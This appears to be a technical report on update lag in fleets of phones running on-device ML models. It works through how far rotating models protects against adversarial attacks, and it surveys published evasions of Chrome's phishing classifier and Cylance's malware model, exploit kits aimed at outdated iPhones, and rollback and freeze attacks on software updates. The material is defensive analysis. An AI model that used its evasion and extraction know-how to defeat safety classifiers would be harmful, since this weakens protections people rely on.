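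Google Play can update apps and some system components separately from Android itself, so a device with an old version of Android can still get a new model. SafetyCore requires Android 9 or later, which 95.3% of the devices in the December 2025 figures had, so the Android version excludes few devices from running a small image classifier of this kind.

This holds only while the phone meets the feature's minimum version, which varies widely. Even the traditional speech model needs Android 12, and 22.2% of devices in the October figures ran older versions. A developer can also raise the minimum later, and phones that received every earlier model then stay on the last one they could run.

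For large models, a phone's hardware usually rules it out before its Android version does. The Pixel 10a is a recent Google phone, but it has too little memory for Gemini Intelligence. The share of devices on Android 13 or older, 43.6%, is therefore a poor estimate of how many cannot take a new model. The actual share is far lower for a model like SafetyCore's and far higher for one like nano-v4, which runs on seven kinds of phone.

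### iPhones

iPhone owners move to new versions much faster. Apple released iOS 27 in mid-September 2026, and by early December it was on 60.7% of the devices in data from TelemetryDeck, a company that supplies usage statistics to app developers, according to Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*. A month earlier, its share had been about 36%. Another 32.3% of devices still had iOS 26.

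These figures probably make the fleet look more up to date than it is. TelemetryDeck's *Orbital Survey* (2026) notes that its data comes mostly from American and European apps and leans towards small developers, whose users tend to be more technically minded. Only 1.7% of devices in the December data ran a version older than iOS 18. Apple's own count in June 2026 put that share at 7% of iPhones, according to TechNave's *79% iPhone users are on iOS 26*, and six months of phone replacements are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

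About nine months after its release, iOS 26 was on 79% of all iPhones and 86% of those introduced in the previous four years, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall* (2026). These figures are Apple's and cover only devices that made a transaction in its App Store. Every iPhone from those four years can run iOS 26, so the remaining 14% had not updated for some reason other than incompatibility, such as the owner's choice, and their owners might still have updated with time or persuasion.

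But a fleet with nearly uniform software can still have several models. In *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee says that all supported devices used the same on-device language model until iOS 27, when the model began to depend on the hardware. The iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models run one with 20 billion weights, while the iPhone 15 Pro models and other iPhones from the 16 onwards run one with 3 billion. Supported phones that have not yet updated have an earlier model with 3 billion weights. An iPhone 16 therefore does not get the larger model even if its owner installs every update promptly.

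### Whether a varied fleet is safer

Fragmentation might also protect users. If every phone ran the same model, one attack could threaten the whole fleet, but an attack that works on nano-v3 may fail on phones still running nano-v2.

Models for different hardware behave differently. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer describes running the same 50 tasks on two phones with a test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and the iPhone 16 completed 30. The tasks required the model to call functions in the developer's app, and the iPhone 16 made 222 calls while the iPhone 17 Pro Max made 67. An Apple employee confirmed that the two phones had different on-device models.

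This test covered ordinary tasks, though, and two models that differ in ability can still share a weakness. Ding and colleagues reduced the transfer of attacks between versions only when they designed the versions to differ. Vendors design hardware variants to fit a phone's memory and chip, so an attack on one variant may still work on another.

The variants are also often related. According to 9to5Google, both sizes of Nano 4 derive from Gemma 4, Google's family of openly available models. Google (2025) says nano-v3 has the same architecture as Gemma 3n, an earlier open model. Attackers can therefore practise on a similar model without extracting anything from a phone. No one appears to have published measurements of how well attacks transfer between hardware variants of one vendor's on-device model.

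Even if attacks transfer badly between variants, the protection depends on whether the variants keep changing. Suppose a fleet has three variants and the vendor never replaces any of them. An attacker can obtain one phone of each kind, extract the three models and build an attack on each. This takes three times the work of attacking a single model, but the attacker has to do it only once, and the attacks keep working as long as people use those phones.

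The attacker could also look for a single input that fools all three. When Ding and colleagues built attacks on seven versions together, the attacks usually worked even against an unseen eighth. An attacker who holds every variant in a frozen fleet has an easier problem, because the input only has to fool models the attacker already has.

If the vendor keeps replacing the model in each group, the attacker has to repeat the work for every group after every release. Variety then adds to the protection from rotation, but the vendor needs a separate successor for each group. A real fleet may contain both phones that get new models and phones that don't. An attack built on nano-v2 in May 2026 may have lost much of its effect on the Pixel 9 by November, when that phone had nano-v3. The same attack would have worked as well as before on the Fold7, where the model was still called nano-v2, unless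 Google had changed its weights.

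## How much of a fleet rotation protects: a worked calculation

Devices that update late and devices that can never update both keep old attacks working, but they limit rotation in different ways. The calculation below separates the two effects. It is original to this report, and its inputs are assumptions, not data from a real fleet.

### The fleet and the attacker

Suppose a vendor releases a new version every *T* days. An attacker obtains each version on the day of its release and needs *x* days to extract it and build a working attack. Group *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the fleet. Each device in the group checks for updates at random times, on average λᵢ times per day, so the mean gap between checks is 1/λᵢ days. A device that checks gets the newest version at once.

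| Group | Share of fleet | Mean gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 70% | 5 days |
| Slow | 20% | 60 days |
| Frozen | 10% | never checks |

The attacker needs 14 days, and the frozen devices all run versions older than that.

When checks happen at random, the chance that a device has not checked for *t* days is e^(−λᵢ*t*). The share of the fleet still running an old version *t* days after a release is therefore

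S(*t*) = 0.7·e^(−*t*/5) + 0.2·e^(−*t*/60) + 0.1

This gives 45% after 7 days, 22% after 30 days and 14% after 90 days. After a week, the quick and slow groups each contribute about 17 to 18 percentage points. After a month, the quick group has almost entirely updated, and the slow and frozen groups make up nearly all of the 22%.

*The Lifetime of Android API vulnerabilities* (Thomas, Beresford and colleagues, 2015) fits an exponential curve of this kind to Google's figures for the spread of new Android versions. In the fitted curve, no devices have the new version for the first 81 days, half have it or a later one after 347 days, and 95% do after 1,230 days. The paper forecast that one security fix would reach 95% of devices around the end of 2017. *The lifetime of an Android API vulnerability* (Carter, Thomas and Beresford) reports that it did so in May 2017, about seven months early.

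Their curve eventually falls to zero because people replace their phones. A permanently frozen 10% is therefore realistic only over periods much shorter than a phone's life, unless other devices keep joining the frozen group.

### The average exposed share

A device is exposed if the version it runs came out more than *x* days ago. Let E be the exposed share of the fleet, averaged over time.

If every device updated instantly, each version would be safe for its first *x* days and then exposed until the vendor replaced it. E would be 1 − *x*/*T*, or zero if the vendor replaced each version before the attack was ready. Monthly releases (*T* = 30) would leave the fleet exposed for 16 of every 30 days, or 53% of the time, and weekly releases would never leave it exposed.

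Research on moving target defence, which repeatedly changes a system so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date, uses the same reasoning. In *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, Li and Zheng (2019) let the attack time vary at random and count the part of each period left after the attack succeeds. If the attack time is fixed and the attacker always targets the right configuration, dividing their result by the period length gives 1 − *x*/*T*. They assume that the system changes over instantaneously, whereas a fleet of phones takes time to update.

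In a monthly cycle with lag, the new version is safe for the first 14 days after release, but devices that have not yet switched run one that is at least 30 days old. The exposed share on day *t* is therefore S(*t*). Adding this up over the 14 days gives the equivalent of 7.2 days with the whole fleet exposed. For the other 16 days, the attacker can attack the newest version too, so every device is exposed. E is (7.2 + 16)/30, or 77%.

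With weekly releases, the two newest versions are always safe, and a device is exposed only if it has missed both. If the newest came out *t* days ago, the older one came out *t* + 7 days ago, so the exposed share is S(*t* + 7). This share falls from 45% to 30% over the week and averages 36%.

Both results follow from one rule: E is the average of S(*t*) over the *T* days that end *x* days after a release, with S equal to 1 before the release. A vendor can apply this rule directly to a measured adoption curve, whatever its shape. For devices that check at random, it gives

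- if *T* ≥ *x*: E = Σ *w*ᵢ · [1 − *x*/*T* + (1 − e^(−λᵢ*x*)) / (λᵢ*T*)]
- if *T* ≤ *x*: E = Σ *w*ᵢ · e^(−λᵢ*x*) · (e^(λᵢ*T*) − 1) / (λᵢ*T*)

The Σ means a sum over the groups. The frozen group contributes its full share, 10%, in both cases.

| Time between releases | E without lag | E with lag |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 84% | 92% |
| 30 days | 53% | 77% |
| 14 days | 0% | 51% |
| 7 days | 0% | 36% |
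| 1 day | 0% | 31% |
| Continuous release | 0% | 30% |

### Why faster releases stop helping

Moving from monthly to weekly releases lowers exposure by 41 percentage points. Moving from weekly to daily takes seven times as many releases and lowers it by only another 5. As the interval shrinks towards zero, E approaches a floor:

floor = S(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · e^(−λᵢ*x*)

Here the floor is 30%, of which the quick group contributes 4 percentage points, the slow group 16 and the frozen group 10. Even a vendor that released a new version every minute could not protect a device that had not checked for updates in 14 days.

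Rotating faster than weekly mostly increases the number of versions in use. At any moment, 95% of the slow devices last checked for updates within the previous 180 days. These devices are spread over about 6 versions with monthly releases, 26 with weekly releases and 180 with daily releases.

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey of moving target defence, describes the usual trade-off between a long interval, which gives attackers time to get in, and a short one, which wastes resources and degrades the service. In a fleet with update lag, shortening the interval also eventually stops helping, even if releases use no resources and don't degrade the service.

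Getting slow devices to check for updates more often helps more than releasing more often. If they checked every 5 days, as the quick ones do, weekly releases would leave 22% of the fleet exposed, less than continuous release would with the original fleet. Exposure also varies widely between users. With weekly releases in the original fleet, a quick device is exposed 13% of the time, a slow one 84% and a frozen one always.

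*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) contains the closest published calculation, a model of the race between patching and exploiting a single software vulnerability. In their model, systems take an average of 144 days to install a patch once it exists. The share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and falls to 8.5% after a year. Lohn and Jackson find that installing patches faster would help more than writing them faster, much as reaching slow devices helps more here than releasing versions faster.

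Their race ends once everyone has patched. Rotation starts a new race with every release, so exposure levels off instead of falling to zero. Where it levels off depends heavily on the adoption curve. If the whole fleet updated at Lohn and Jackson's rate, exposure to a 14-day attacker would not fall below 91%. If a model came only with new Android versions and followed Thomas and colleagues' fitted curve, rotation at any pace would leave the whole fleet exposed, because no device updates in the first 81 days.

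### Attacks that survive a rotation

So far, an attack has failed completely against any version the attacker has not yet broken. In practice, some attacks transfer. Let τ be the chance that an attack works on such a version. The share of devices on which it succeeds is then

E + (1 − E)·τ

This assumes that attacks always work on exposed devices. When rotation lowers E by one percentage point, the attacker's success now falls by only 1 − τ points.

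If we use the 86.6% that Shan and colleagues measured without Neo's filter, moving from monthly to weekly releases lowers the attacker's success only from 97% to 91%. If we use Ding and colleagues' 19% for their object classifier, the same change lowers the attacker's success from 82% to 48%.

A value measured on a model in commercial use falls between these. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a file-type identification model that Gmail uses to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same weights it used in Gmail, and white-box attacks on them succeeded about 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained the model from a different random starting point, attacks that altered ten bytes of a file transferred 35% of the time. With that τ, weekly rotation would leave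 the attacker succeeding on 58% of devices.

The researchers then developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it just 20% of the time.

A vendor that makes each version by extending the last one may do much worse. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained image classifiers in ten stages, adding ten categories at each stage. They built attacks on earlier stages and tried them on the final one. With a standard white-box method, attacks built on the ninth stage succeeded 74 to 98% of the time, depending on how the classifier was trained. Attacks built on the first stage still succeeded 70 to 84% of the time. With a stronger combination of methods, attacks built on the ninth stage succeeded less often, 38 to 73% of the time.

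These classifiers gained new categories at each stage, which an ordinary monthly update might not add, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that τ may depend on the pace of release. A vendor with only a week to prepare each version has less time to make it different, and the resulting rise in τ could cancel some of the fall in E.

### One leaked version or all of them

The formula for E assumes that the attacker extracts every version. Rotation works much better against an attacker who has only one version. With monthly releases, 70% of devices run the leaked version on the day the attack is ready. With weekly releases, the vendor has already replaced that version by then, and only 15% of devices still run it, a share that averages 9% over the following week.

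With τ at 19%, the attacker with one version succeeds on 26% of devices during that week. An attacker who has collected every version, and can match the attack to each device's version, succeeds on 48%. If this attacker also builds attacks on all the old versions together, τ rises. With the 75.2% that Ding and colleagues measured for such attacks, the attacker succeeds on 84% of devices.

Fast rotation also lets the collector gather versions more quickly. Shan and colleagues found a limit of 7 to 10 leaks for Neo. If every release leaks, a vendor that ships monthly reaches that limit in 7 to 10 months, and one that ships weekly reaches it in 7 to 10 weeks.

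Attackers may not need to collect real versions. Nasr and colleagues found that when they trained more substitute models and built attacks that fooled all of them, the transferred attacks succeeded almost as often as direct ones. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) used a similar method against defences that switch between several malware detectors. The attacker trained a varied set of substitutes and used only inputs that fooled enough of them. This and the paper's other new attack strategies raised the evasion rate by up to 50% over earlier strategies, even though the attackers did not know that the target was changing.

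### Where the assumptions break

Real devices do not check independently. Phones of the same model may all wait for one manufacturer and so become exposed together. This doesn't necessarily change the average, but it makes the worst weeks worse. Checking at fixed intervals would lower exposure. If quick devices checked exactly every 5 days and slow ones every 60, the floor would be 25% instead of 30%.

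A staged rollout raises exposure if the attacker's phone is in the first group to receive each version. If the rest of the fleet has to wait another week, only 7 of the attacker's 14 days remain once other devices can update. Exposure with weekly releases rises from 36% to 67%, and the floor rises from 30% to 45%. A gradual rollout over the same week would produce values in between.

The assumption most likely to fail is that *x* stays constant. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn a software patch into a working exploit, notes that this work has often taken days or weeks and that agents could shorten it substantially. If the same happened with models and *x* fell from 14 days to 3, exposure with weekly releases would rise to 92%, and continuous release would still leave 67% of the fleet exposed.

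Exposure would rise even if the vendor also used AI and sped up as much as the attacker. If the attacker needed 7 days instead of 14, and the vendor released a version every 3.5 days instead of every 7, exposure would rise from 36% to 53%, because devices would still check for updates no more often than before. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model, in which speeding up attack and defence equally can shift the bottleneck and make the defender worse off.

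Finally, the calculation assumes a fixed set of devices. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing servers that run Ollama, a program for hosting language models locally. For each of five security fixes, only 0.43 to 2.90% of the internet addresses running an older version had upgraded in place by the end of the study. Between 30 and 65% disappeared, while 882 to 1,796 new addresses appeared with versions that lacked the fix. These are not exact counts of machines, because a server's address can change. But new arrivals can keep an old version in use, and a phone that left the factory with an old model might do the same until it updates.

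### Attackers who strike at random and attackers who choose

An attacker who picks devices at random has an E + (1 − E)·τ chance of success per attempt. Even this attacker does well if one success is enough. At the 30% floor, with no transfer, ten attempts on different random devices give a 97% chance of reaching at least one exposed device.

An attacker who can recognise exposed devices and attack only those succeeds every time, whatever the value of E, which amounts to replacing E with 1 in the formula. Faster rotation leaves this attacker with fewer targets but does not protect the ones that remain.

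Most attackers would recognise exposed devices imperfectly. Suppose an attacker's test picks out 80% of exposed devices but also 10% of the others. Of the devices it selects, 96% are exposed with monthly releases and 82% with weekly releases. Without transfer, moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts a random attacker's success by more than half, from 77% to 36%, but cuts the success of an attacker using this test by only about a seventh.

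## Attackers who aim at devices left behind

How much the devices left behind matter depends on who attacks them. A fraudster may send the same altered input to millions of people without caring whom it reaches, while a spy wants one particular person's device. The attacker may also be the device's owner, trying to get past a check on it such as a bank's face recognition.

None of the cases below involves an attacker targeting devices because they ran an old model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because an on-device model that is fooled produces its wrong answer on the user's phone, where the vendor usually cannot see it. The closest cases involve old operating systems, whose flaws attackers have exploited years after a fix was released.

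Fraudsters and spies can prepare in the same way, by studying the model on their own phone and then sending inputs to phones they do not control. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of such attacks on 245 different models from real apps. Standard methods worked directly on only 6.53% of the models. The researchers could attack 47.35% after working out how each app prepared the model's inputs and used its outputs.

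### Phishing and malware sent to everyone

Chrome has long included a model that looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues fully recovered 84.8% of the 2,130 rules that this model used to score pages. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the model. The score of a fake Chase Bank login page fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784, below the 0.5 at which Chrome treated a page as suspicious. Chrome had over a billion users, and the same altered page could get past every copy of Chrome with that model.

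When the model on the device scored a page 0.5 or more, Chrome sent the page's address to Google's servers and blocked the page if they identified it as phishing. Google can replace whatever runs on its servers at any time, but a page that scored below 0.5 never triggered this second check, so an old model on the device can cancel out the benefit of a new one on the server.

Phishers have little need to find devices with the old model, because a failed attempt loses them almost nothing. Finding those devices would also be difficult. A website can usually see which version of Chrome a visitor has, but this doesn't reliably show which phishing-detection model they have, because Chrome downloads new versions of the model separately.

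A phisher who sends to everyone is in the same position as the attacker in the worked example who picks devices at random. Rotation helps against both roughly in proportion to the number of devices that receive the new model.

Updated devices can also protect outdated ones. If a new model flags a page and Google confirms that it is phishing, Google can add the address to the blacklist that Chrome checks before loading any page, even on devices with an old model. Phishers therefore have some reason to prefer old devices after all, since a page shown only to those devices may take longer to discover.

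*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that the 2016 technique still worked on Chrome's rule-based classifier. The paper does not report whether the pages altered in 2016 would still have passed, so the result shows only that an attacker could repeat the work. By then Google had added a neural network that examines an image of each page. The researchers altered 135 phishing pages that this network could detect, and all of them got past it.

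Each altered image took an average of 10.7 minutes to produce on a CPU. That excludes the time needed to extract the model and work out how Chrome uses it, but an attacker has to do much of that work only once. If the next version has the same design, a new attack could take far less than the 14 days in the worked example.

The same study also contains evidence for rotation. When the researchers retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected all the other 85. A successor may therefore stop an old attack almost completely if the vendor trains it on examples of that attack. The researchers did not attack the retrained network, but they advise against keeping the same weights for long.

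On 18 July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get known malware past the neural network in the antivirus product Cylance. The vendor did not yet have a fix. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, says the technique reportedly worked for about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance found a success rate of 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC judged that even unsophisticated attackers could use the technique.

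The fix had to reach both Cylance's servers and its customers' computers. On 21 July, Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), announced that it had fixed the scoring in the cloud and would send new software to the computers over the next few days. It had promised the automatic fix to customers "running current versions". CERT/CC wrote on 1 August that products that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have installed the patch.

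A computer that had stayed offline would therefore have kept the weakness after the attack became public, and one with an old release of the product may have too. Neither organisation says how many such computers there were or reports any attacks on them.

Cylance strengthened its model, added checks for tampering, and removed the file features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC still expected that attackers could manipulate the remaining features enough to evade the model. If that was right, skilled attackers could have found a new way past the updated product. Computers without the update would have been most useful to attackers who could only copy the published attack.

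### Attackers who want a particular victim

A spy can check whether a victim has an old device, but cannot choose the victim on that basis. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a set of iPhone attack tools that checked for old operating systems. When someone opened a web page containing Coruna, it identified the iPhone model and iOS version and loaded a matching attack. Its 23 exploits covered versions from iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023, but it did not work on the latest version.

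Google first found parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. It exploited flaws that included one Apple had fixed in January 2024. In summer 2025, a suspected Russian espionage group placed Coruna on Ukrainian websites, which delivered it only to selected iPhone users in a particular area. According to *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances*, Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna exploit them.

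By the end of 2025, criminals were using the same tools on fake finance websites to attack iPhone visitors from any location and try to steal their cryptocurrency. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iOS devices, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). When software checks each device's version automatically, even attackers who target people indiscriminately can match the attack to the device.

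A similar collection for on-device models would contain an attack for each version still in use. But attackers would find it harder to choose the right one, because they often cannot see which version a device has. For example, someone who sends a picture usually cannot even see whether the recipient's phone blurred it.

Fragmentation makes the choice easier, because an attacker who knows which phone a victim has can often look up its generation of Gemini Nano in Google's public list. The attacker learns much less from the phone's name if the phone can run the newest model but has not yet downloaded it.

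Rotation protects a particular victim only while their device runs a version the attacker has not broken. If the device updates quickly, rotation helps against a single attempt, but a patient attacker can try again later.

### Flaws that stay usable after a fix

Even people who install every update can be left behind. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reviews the zero-days of 2022, which are flaws that attackers exploit before users can get a fix. It finds that long delays in Android updates let attackers use publicly known flaws as if they were zero-days.

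One such flaw was in the software for ARM's Mali graphics processors. A researcher reported it to Google's Android security team in July 2022, and ARM released a fixed version in October. Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but did not include the fix in Android's security updates until April 2023.

In December 2022, Google found attackers targeting the newest version of Samsung's web browser, which was built on a seven-month-old version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. The attackers used one flaw that Google had already fixed in newer versions of Chrome and another that ARM had fixed in its Mali graphics driver in January 2022. Android's security updates did not include the Mali fix until June 2023, 17 months after ARM released it.

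People with affected phones had no fix to install, so these attackers did not have to search for neglected phones. The same could happen with a model if a vendor released a successor on its own phones months before other manufacturers delivered it. Every customer of the slower manufacturers would be exposed, including those who installed updates promptly.

### Owners who keep the old version

If the current model has a known weakness, a device's owner can keep that version by turning off updates, without having to search for an old one. Exploiting the weakness may take no technical skill, because someone else can make an altered picture that works for everyone with that version.

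Many on-device checks, such as phishing filters and scam warnings, protect the device's owner, who would gain nothing by fooling them. Owners do have a reason to fool a check that serves someone else, such as a bank that confirms its customers' identities with the phone's camera. A child may also want to get past a nudity filter, like SafetyCore's, that a parent has turned on.

Rotation does very little against a device owner who declines updates, unless someone else can refuse the old version. A bank may be able to do this because its app has to contact the bank before it can move money. No one can do this for a filter that works entirely offline.

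An owner with technical skill and full control of the phone may not need the old model. Researchers who study on-device models already alter apps on their own phones to observe what the models do, and an owner with the same access could change how an app behaves. Keeping an old version is more useful to people without that skill or access. It is not known how many people would decline an update to keep an old model.

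### What a new release gives away

An attacker may be able to identify a flaw by comparing a program before and after a fix, then exploit it on devices that have not updated. In a discussion of espionage linked to China, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups is shrinking. Attackers can also learn about flaws from public reports, so comparing programs may not explain the whole change.

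Releasing a retrained neural network is much less likely than releasing a software update to increase the danger to devices still waiting for it. Attackers usually compare two versions of a program to find a flaw they do not yet know. An attacker who has the old model's weights can already calculate an attack on it, so the new version adds little. Retraining can also change a great many weights at once, and a changed weight does not point to a particular weakness as a changed line of code can.

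Models with readable rules or features are more like code, because comparing two versions can show what changed. Chrome's rule-based classifier gave a weight to each rule about a page's address, links, words and structure, so a comparison could show which rules Google had added, removed or reweighted. When Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, a similar comparison might have shown attackers which features they could still manipulate on computers without the fix.

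Attackers can also compare the outputs of the old and new models. If the new version catches harmful content that the old one misses, that content may get past devices still running the old version without any alteration. This would mostly help attackers who lack the skill to build adversarial examples. Comparing outputs is also the closest equivalent to learning from a software patch, because it shows which mistakes the vendor has corrected.

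Comparing weights may help an attacker more against the new version than against the old one. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, compared models in Android apps with the public models developers had built them from. Identical weights showed which layers the developers had left unchanged. One model, with only its final layers retrained, shared about 98.7% of its layers with the original. Huang and Chen used such comparisons to build similar models, and attacks developed on those models succeeded against 38 of 53 apps (71.7%).

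A vendor that retrained only the last few layers for each release would give attackers the same kind of information. They could see which layers had not changed and might expect attacks that exploit those layers to still work on the new release. Huang and Chen did not compare successive releases, so this is a prediction from related evidence. Software has a comparable problem with incomplete fixes. Google found that 17 of the 41 zero-days it counted in 2022 were variants of flaws that were already public.

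If a vendor that usually releases a model every three months replaces one after two weeks, attackers may guess that the old one has a serious weakness. Rotating models on a fixed schedule avoids this signal, provided the vendor can wait for the next scheduled release.

### Whether old devices are worth attacking

The available numbers suggest that enough old devices remain in use to interest attackers. The security companies iVerify and Lookout estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones still ran vulnerable versions of iOS in March 2026, according to Compare the Cloud. Companies that sell security products have an interest in large estimates, but even a much smaller number would be enough for fraud. Old versions of Android are also still common.

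Attacks on old phones can also require less skill over time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second set of iPhone attacks, which surveillance companies and suspected government groups had used since at least November 2025. It initially used several zero-days, so updating would not at first have protected every victim. Compare the Cloud reports that someone later posted it publicly, which made it available to people who could not have built it. A published attack on an on-device model could likewise remain useful against the devices left behind after most had updated.

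The owners of old phones may have less money to steal, though there is little evidence on this. The criminals who used Coruna searched for cryptocurrency on phones whose software was about two years old or more, so at least one group thought such phones were worth attacking. Kumar and Peck found that some outdated devices belong to businesses.

The objection that old models are hard to identify has more support. Coruna shows that attackers can recognise an old operating system automatically, but a model's version is often hidden. The objection is weaker for phones that cannot run the newest model, because an attacker who knows the name of the phone may be able to infer that its model is old.

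Attackers may also prefer to exploit other weaknesses on an old phone. Coruna could take control of the whole device, which is worth much more to a thief than a wrong answer from one model. This is a strong objection for phones with old operating systems, but a phone can have the latest security fixes and still run an old model. Vendors sometimes fix old systems too. Apple released updates for iOS 15 and iOS 16 after the Coruna reports, according to 9to5Mac's *Google reveals another exploit chain affecting outdated iPhones*. A phisher may also need only to get a page past the filter, not to control the phone.

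The best-supported objection is that attackers often do not need old devices. Charrier and colleagues counted 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2025, so well-funded attackers could compromise even fully updated phones. Current models can be just as vulnerable. All 135 of the pages that Miao and colleagues altered got past Chrome's newer classifier. Attackers have little reason to look for old models while the newest ones are this easy to fool, but they would have more reason if rotation began to work.

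## What rollback protection guarantees for software

An attacker who can reinstall an old model on an updated device does not need to find a device that missed the update. Vendors of ordinary software face the same kind of attack, and several published designs defend against it.

A vendor signs each update with a secret key, and devices check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the vendor unaltered, but not that it is current. If version 6 of a program fixes a serious flaw, version 5 still has a valid signature, and a device that checks nothing else will accept either version.

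### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

An attacker can exploit this gap without forging anything. The definitions below follow *Security*, a guide from The Update Framework, a project that develops a specification for secure software updates. Suppose a camera's manufacturer fixed a flaw in version 6 of its software and has since released version 8.

- In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the device has already seen. The camera has version 8, and the attacker gets it to install version 5.
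- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the device has already seen, so that it never learns of newer ones. The camera has version 5, and whenever it asks for updates, it receives an old signed list on which version 5 is the newest.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that the vendor never offered together. The camera receives version 8 of its main program with version 5 of a component that the program relies on.

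A device can detect a rollback by comparing version numbers, but this doesn't help against a freeze, because the device never receives a lower number. *Attacks on Package Managers*, by Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A malicious server can keep a computer on an insecure version by replaying an old file list whose signature is still valid.

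### How package managers failed

Linux systems usually install software through a package manager, which downloads each program and whatever else it needs. The files often come from mirrors, which are servers where outside organisations host copies of the official collection. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied ten package managers. They assumed an attacker who could answer a computer's download requests and had old signed files but no signing key.

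All ten package managers were open to freeze attacks. Three used no signatures, so an attacker could supply malicious software. Three others, including the one in Debian and Ubuntu, could check a signed list covering the whole collection of packages. This prevented attackers from mixing packages of different dates, but none of the three checked whether a newly downloaded list was older than the previous one. The lists already contained a date, so the developers only had to add the comparison.

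Most of the package managers would not replace an installed package with an older version. With these, a rollback attack worked only on a first install, while a freeze attack could also keep installed packages out of date.

The researchers easily got into a position to attack. They invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and offered to host official mirrors for five Linux distributions. All five accepted, and military and government computers were among those that contacted the mirrors. The researchers estimated that an attacker with one mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of computers a week. The estimate is rough because they had no good data on which old packages attackers could exploit, so they picked packages at random to count as vulnerable.

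They recommended refusing any list older than the last one, which stops rollback, and giving each list an expiry date, which limits a freeze. Both ideas became part of The Update Framework, which grew out of this research from late 2009.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework can protect any kind of file because it checks signed metadata about the files. It uses four main kinds of metadata file. A root file lists the keys that may sign the others. A targets file lists the length and hash of each software file. A snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file, and a timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. Each metadata file has its own version number and expiry date.

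When a device looks for an update, it goes through these steps:

1. It notes the time, so that a file cannot expire partway through the update.
2. Starting from the root file it came with, it downloads each later root file in turn. Each needs enough signatures from both the previous keys and the new ones.
3. It downloads the timestamp file. A version number lower than the saved one indicates a rollback attack, and an equal number means that nothing has changed. If the file has expired, someone may be attempting a freeze.
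4. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp file identifies. No targets file may have a lower version number than before or have disappeared from the list.
5. It downloads the targets file and checks that its version matches the snapshot.
6. It downloads the software and checks its length and hash.

The version numbers stop rollback, and the snapshot stops mix-and-match attacks by fixing one set of targets files. The expiry dates only limit a freeze attack, because an attacker who controls a device's connection can always block updates. Once the timestamp file expires, however, the device can detect that something is wrong.

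These version numbers belong to the metadata, not the software, so a vendor whose new release fails can go back to an earlier program by listing it in a new targets file with a higher version number. An attacker cannot do this without the signing keys.

In a fast-forward attack, someone who has stolen the vendor's keys raises the version numbers so far that devices mistake later genuine files for rollbacks. To recover, the vendor replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, and devices then delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files.

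Freeze protection also requires an automated process to keep signing new timestamp files, even when the software hasn't changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this by far the most controversial part of the design and describes the threat as fairly narrow. But without freeze protection, a device cannot tell a blocked update from a month in which the vendor released nothing.

The framework's protection depends on being able to trust the root keys that came with the device, the people who hold the signing keys, and the device's clock. It is designed to stop an attacker on the network or at a mirror. The specification requires a device to save its metadata in storage that survives a restart, but someone who controls the device may be able to replace the saved files with old copies.

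### Android Verified Boot

Android Verified Boot checks the operating system each time a phone starts. The bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, verifies the signature on each system image and then looks at a number inside it, the rollback index. According to Android's documentation, the phone also stores the last index it has seen, and the bootloader accepts an image only if

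image's rollback index ≥ stored rollback index

If the stored index is 5, the bootloader rejects an image with index 4 and accepts one with 5 or 6. An image can have several indexes for different parts of the system, and all of them have to pass. Manufacturers are supposed to raise the index as they fix security flaws. The check doesn't distinguish between two releases with the same index, so an attacker can still move a phone from the later release to the earlier one.

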